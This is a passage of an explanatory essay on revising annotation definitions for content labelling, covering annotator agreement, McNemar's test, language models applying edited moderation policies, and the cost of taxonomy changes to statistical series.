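The Amazon team reworded its scale because all four annotators agreed on only 22% of the 973 pairs. Annotators had understood the old labels ("critical", "significant", "beneficial", "marginal" and "irrelevant") differently, so the team replaced them with "always", "usually", "often", "sometimes" and "not necessary". For mentoring, verbal communication counted as required because it is always necessary, while written communication did not because it is only sometimes necessary.

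The new question is easier to answer, because one counterexample rules out "always". But the annotators applied the new scale in group discussions, and the study reports no fresh test in which they used it independently, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much from the discussions.

A full revision would include that test. Take the two people who marked threats in the first section, with a kappa of 0.58 and 40 disagreements in 1,000 posts. Suppose other experts relabel the disputed posts blind and also split, mostly over posts that wish someone harm. The platform could change its definition as follows:

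- **Old wording:** "Mark any post that threatens a person or group with violence."
- **New wording:** "Mark a post if the writer states or implies that they, or people they call on, will physically harm an identifiable person or group. Do not mark a post that only hopes harm will happen."

Two people who did not write the new definition then label 1,000 fresh posts. Both mark 36 posts, each marks six that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 952. They disagree on 12 posts, compared with 40 before, and kappa is 0.85.

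The platform also has to test the model under the new wording. You and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the old wording alone is right on 4 posts and the new wording alone on 18, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18-4)^2}{18+4} \approx 8.9$$

which is well above 3.84, the usual cut-off for significance. Part of this gain is automatic if the reference labels follow the new definition, because the old prompt never contained it. The platform should therefore also apply the two-question rule again and ask whether people now agree well enough and whether the model matches them.

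Each person now marks 42 posts instead of 50, largely because hostile wishes no longer count. If moderators need to see hostile wishes, the platform should give those posts their own label, because otherwise it has improved agreement by no longer measuring something it cares about.

### Definitions written for models to apply

A classifier trained on old labels needs new labels when the definition changes, but a language model can apply a new definition as soon as someone edits its instructions. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that this removes the long delay between changing a platform's policy and enforcing it. Willner describes taking about an hour to build a labeller that detects requests to undress real people in photographs.

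Willner co-founded Zentropi, which develops this kind of product, so the claims need independent tests. Willner says the labeller had not yet been tested on a second dataset and would probably be less accurate on one. Willner also says the approach suits categories on which people can reasonably agree, and may not suit highly subjective ones. This is a substantial limit for labelling hate speech and satire.

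Editing a policy takes minutes, but checking the edit still requires new human labels. A platform that changes its policy wording every week without checking will not know whether a rise in violations comes from a change in user behaviour or from the new wording.

The model may also apply the usual meaning of a label's name instead of the new text. Tai and Li test for this by replacing the names with codes such as L001 and leaving the definitions unchanged. If performance drops sharply, the model was relying partly on the names. An organisation that defines "severe" or "threat" in an unusual way should run this test before trusting a revision.

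Models can also help find the definitions that need work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to choose which labels to ask an expert about. A model then rewrites the definition, but its instructions allow only rules that the expert stated or clearly implied, and require it to leave open anything the expert left open. This is a sensible division of work, because a model that filled the gaps itself would be setting policy. Comparing models won't find definitions that they all misread in the same way, so experts should also review some labels on which the models agree.

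### When disagreement is information

A serious objection is that some disagreement reflects real differences of view. Two people may understand a joke about immigrants equally well and still differ on whether it is hateful. A tighter definition would make their labels match, but only by requiring one of them to record the other's opinion. Nakamura and colleagues add that the easiest rules to apply consistently, such as counting a keyword, often fail to capture the concept researchers care about.

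This is a good reason to keep individual labels instead of storing only the majority's. But not every disagreement is worth preserving, because some annotators make mistakes or lack the relevant knowledge. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, ordinary annotators mostly chose "no error", while the medical experts and fact checkers who adjudicated mostly chose "error". The two groups labelled different subsets of the text, so their results aren't directly comparable, but clearly a majority of annotators could miss an error that a specialist would catch.

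*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to separate mistakes from differences of view. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Later they judged all 1,933 pairs of label and explanation, including their own, without knowing who had written them or having to reach a consensus. A label is probably a mistake if even the annotator who chose it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate reading if other people find it reasonable.

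The organisation also has to decide whether a label should record readers' reactions or apply a rule. The answer to "Do readers find this post offensive?" is a distribution of readers' opinions. "Does this post break our rule?" needs one answer, because the platform will either remove the post or leave it up. A precise rule is fairer to users in that case, provided the platform admits that the rule reflects its own choice and doesn't present the result as a measure of what everyone finds hateful.

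An agency can publish a statistic as a range to show the remaining disagreement. If all labellers call 4% of posts hateful and only some call another 6% hateful, it can report 4% to 10%. Nakamura and colleagues develop a similar method that uses disagreement among models to bound the results of later analyses. This is much cheaper than having several people label everything, but the bounds will be too narrow if the models agree on labels that many people would reject.

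### What a revision costs

Revising a definition breaks the time series. In the threat example, the share of marked posts fell from 5.0% to 4.2%, and a reader who didn't know about the new wording could conclude that the platform had become safer. The usual remedy is to label the same sample under both definitions and measure the difference. The sample may have to be large, because the estimate can be imprecise even with 1,000 posts. If 10 of them lose the label and two gain it, the estimated break is 0.8 percentage points, plus or minus about 0.7.

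Large surveys can take years to switch to a revised taxonomy. The US government published its current occupation codes in November 2017. According to the Job Center of Wisconsin, the national wage estimates for May 2019 still combined four rounds of data under the old codes with two under the new, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics published them under temporary hybrid codes. The estimates for May 2021, due in summer 2022, were to be the first based only on the new codes. The Bureau expects the next revision to be complete by early 2027 and in use from 2028.

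Relabelling is slow because the hard items take the longest. The Amazon annotators spent about 50 hours settling 759 disputed pairs. At that pace, 10,000 items would take more than 650 hours. As with the injury codes, merging labels avoids most of this work, but splitting them does not.

When the taxonomy is revised, trained classifiers need new training data, and people have to do more of the labelling in the meantime. This probably happened when automated injury coding fell in 2023. Language models avoid most of the retraining, but the organisation still has to replace its reference labels, reset its confidence thresholds and repeat its audits.

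These costs are a reason to collect proposed changes and make them together on a fixed date, such as the start of a survey year. An organisation shouldn't wait if a faulty definition is hiding something dangerous. It can add a temporary label for the new cases and keep recording the old label until the next full revision, so that the published series continues.
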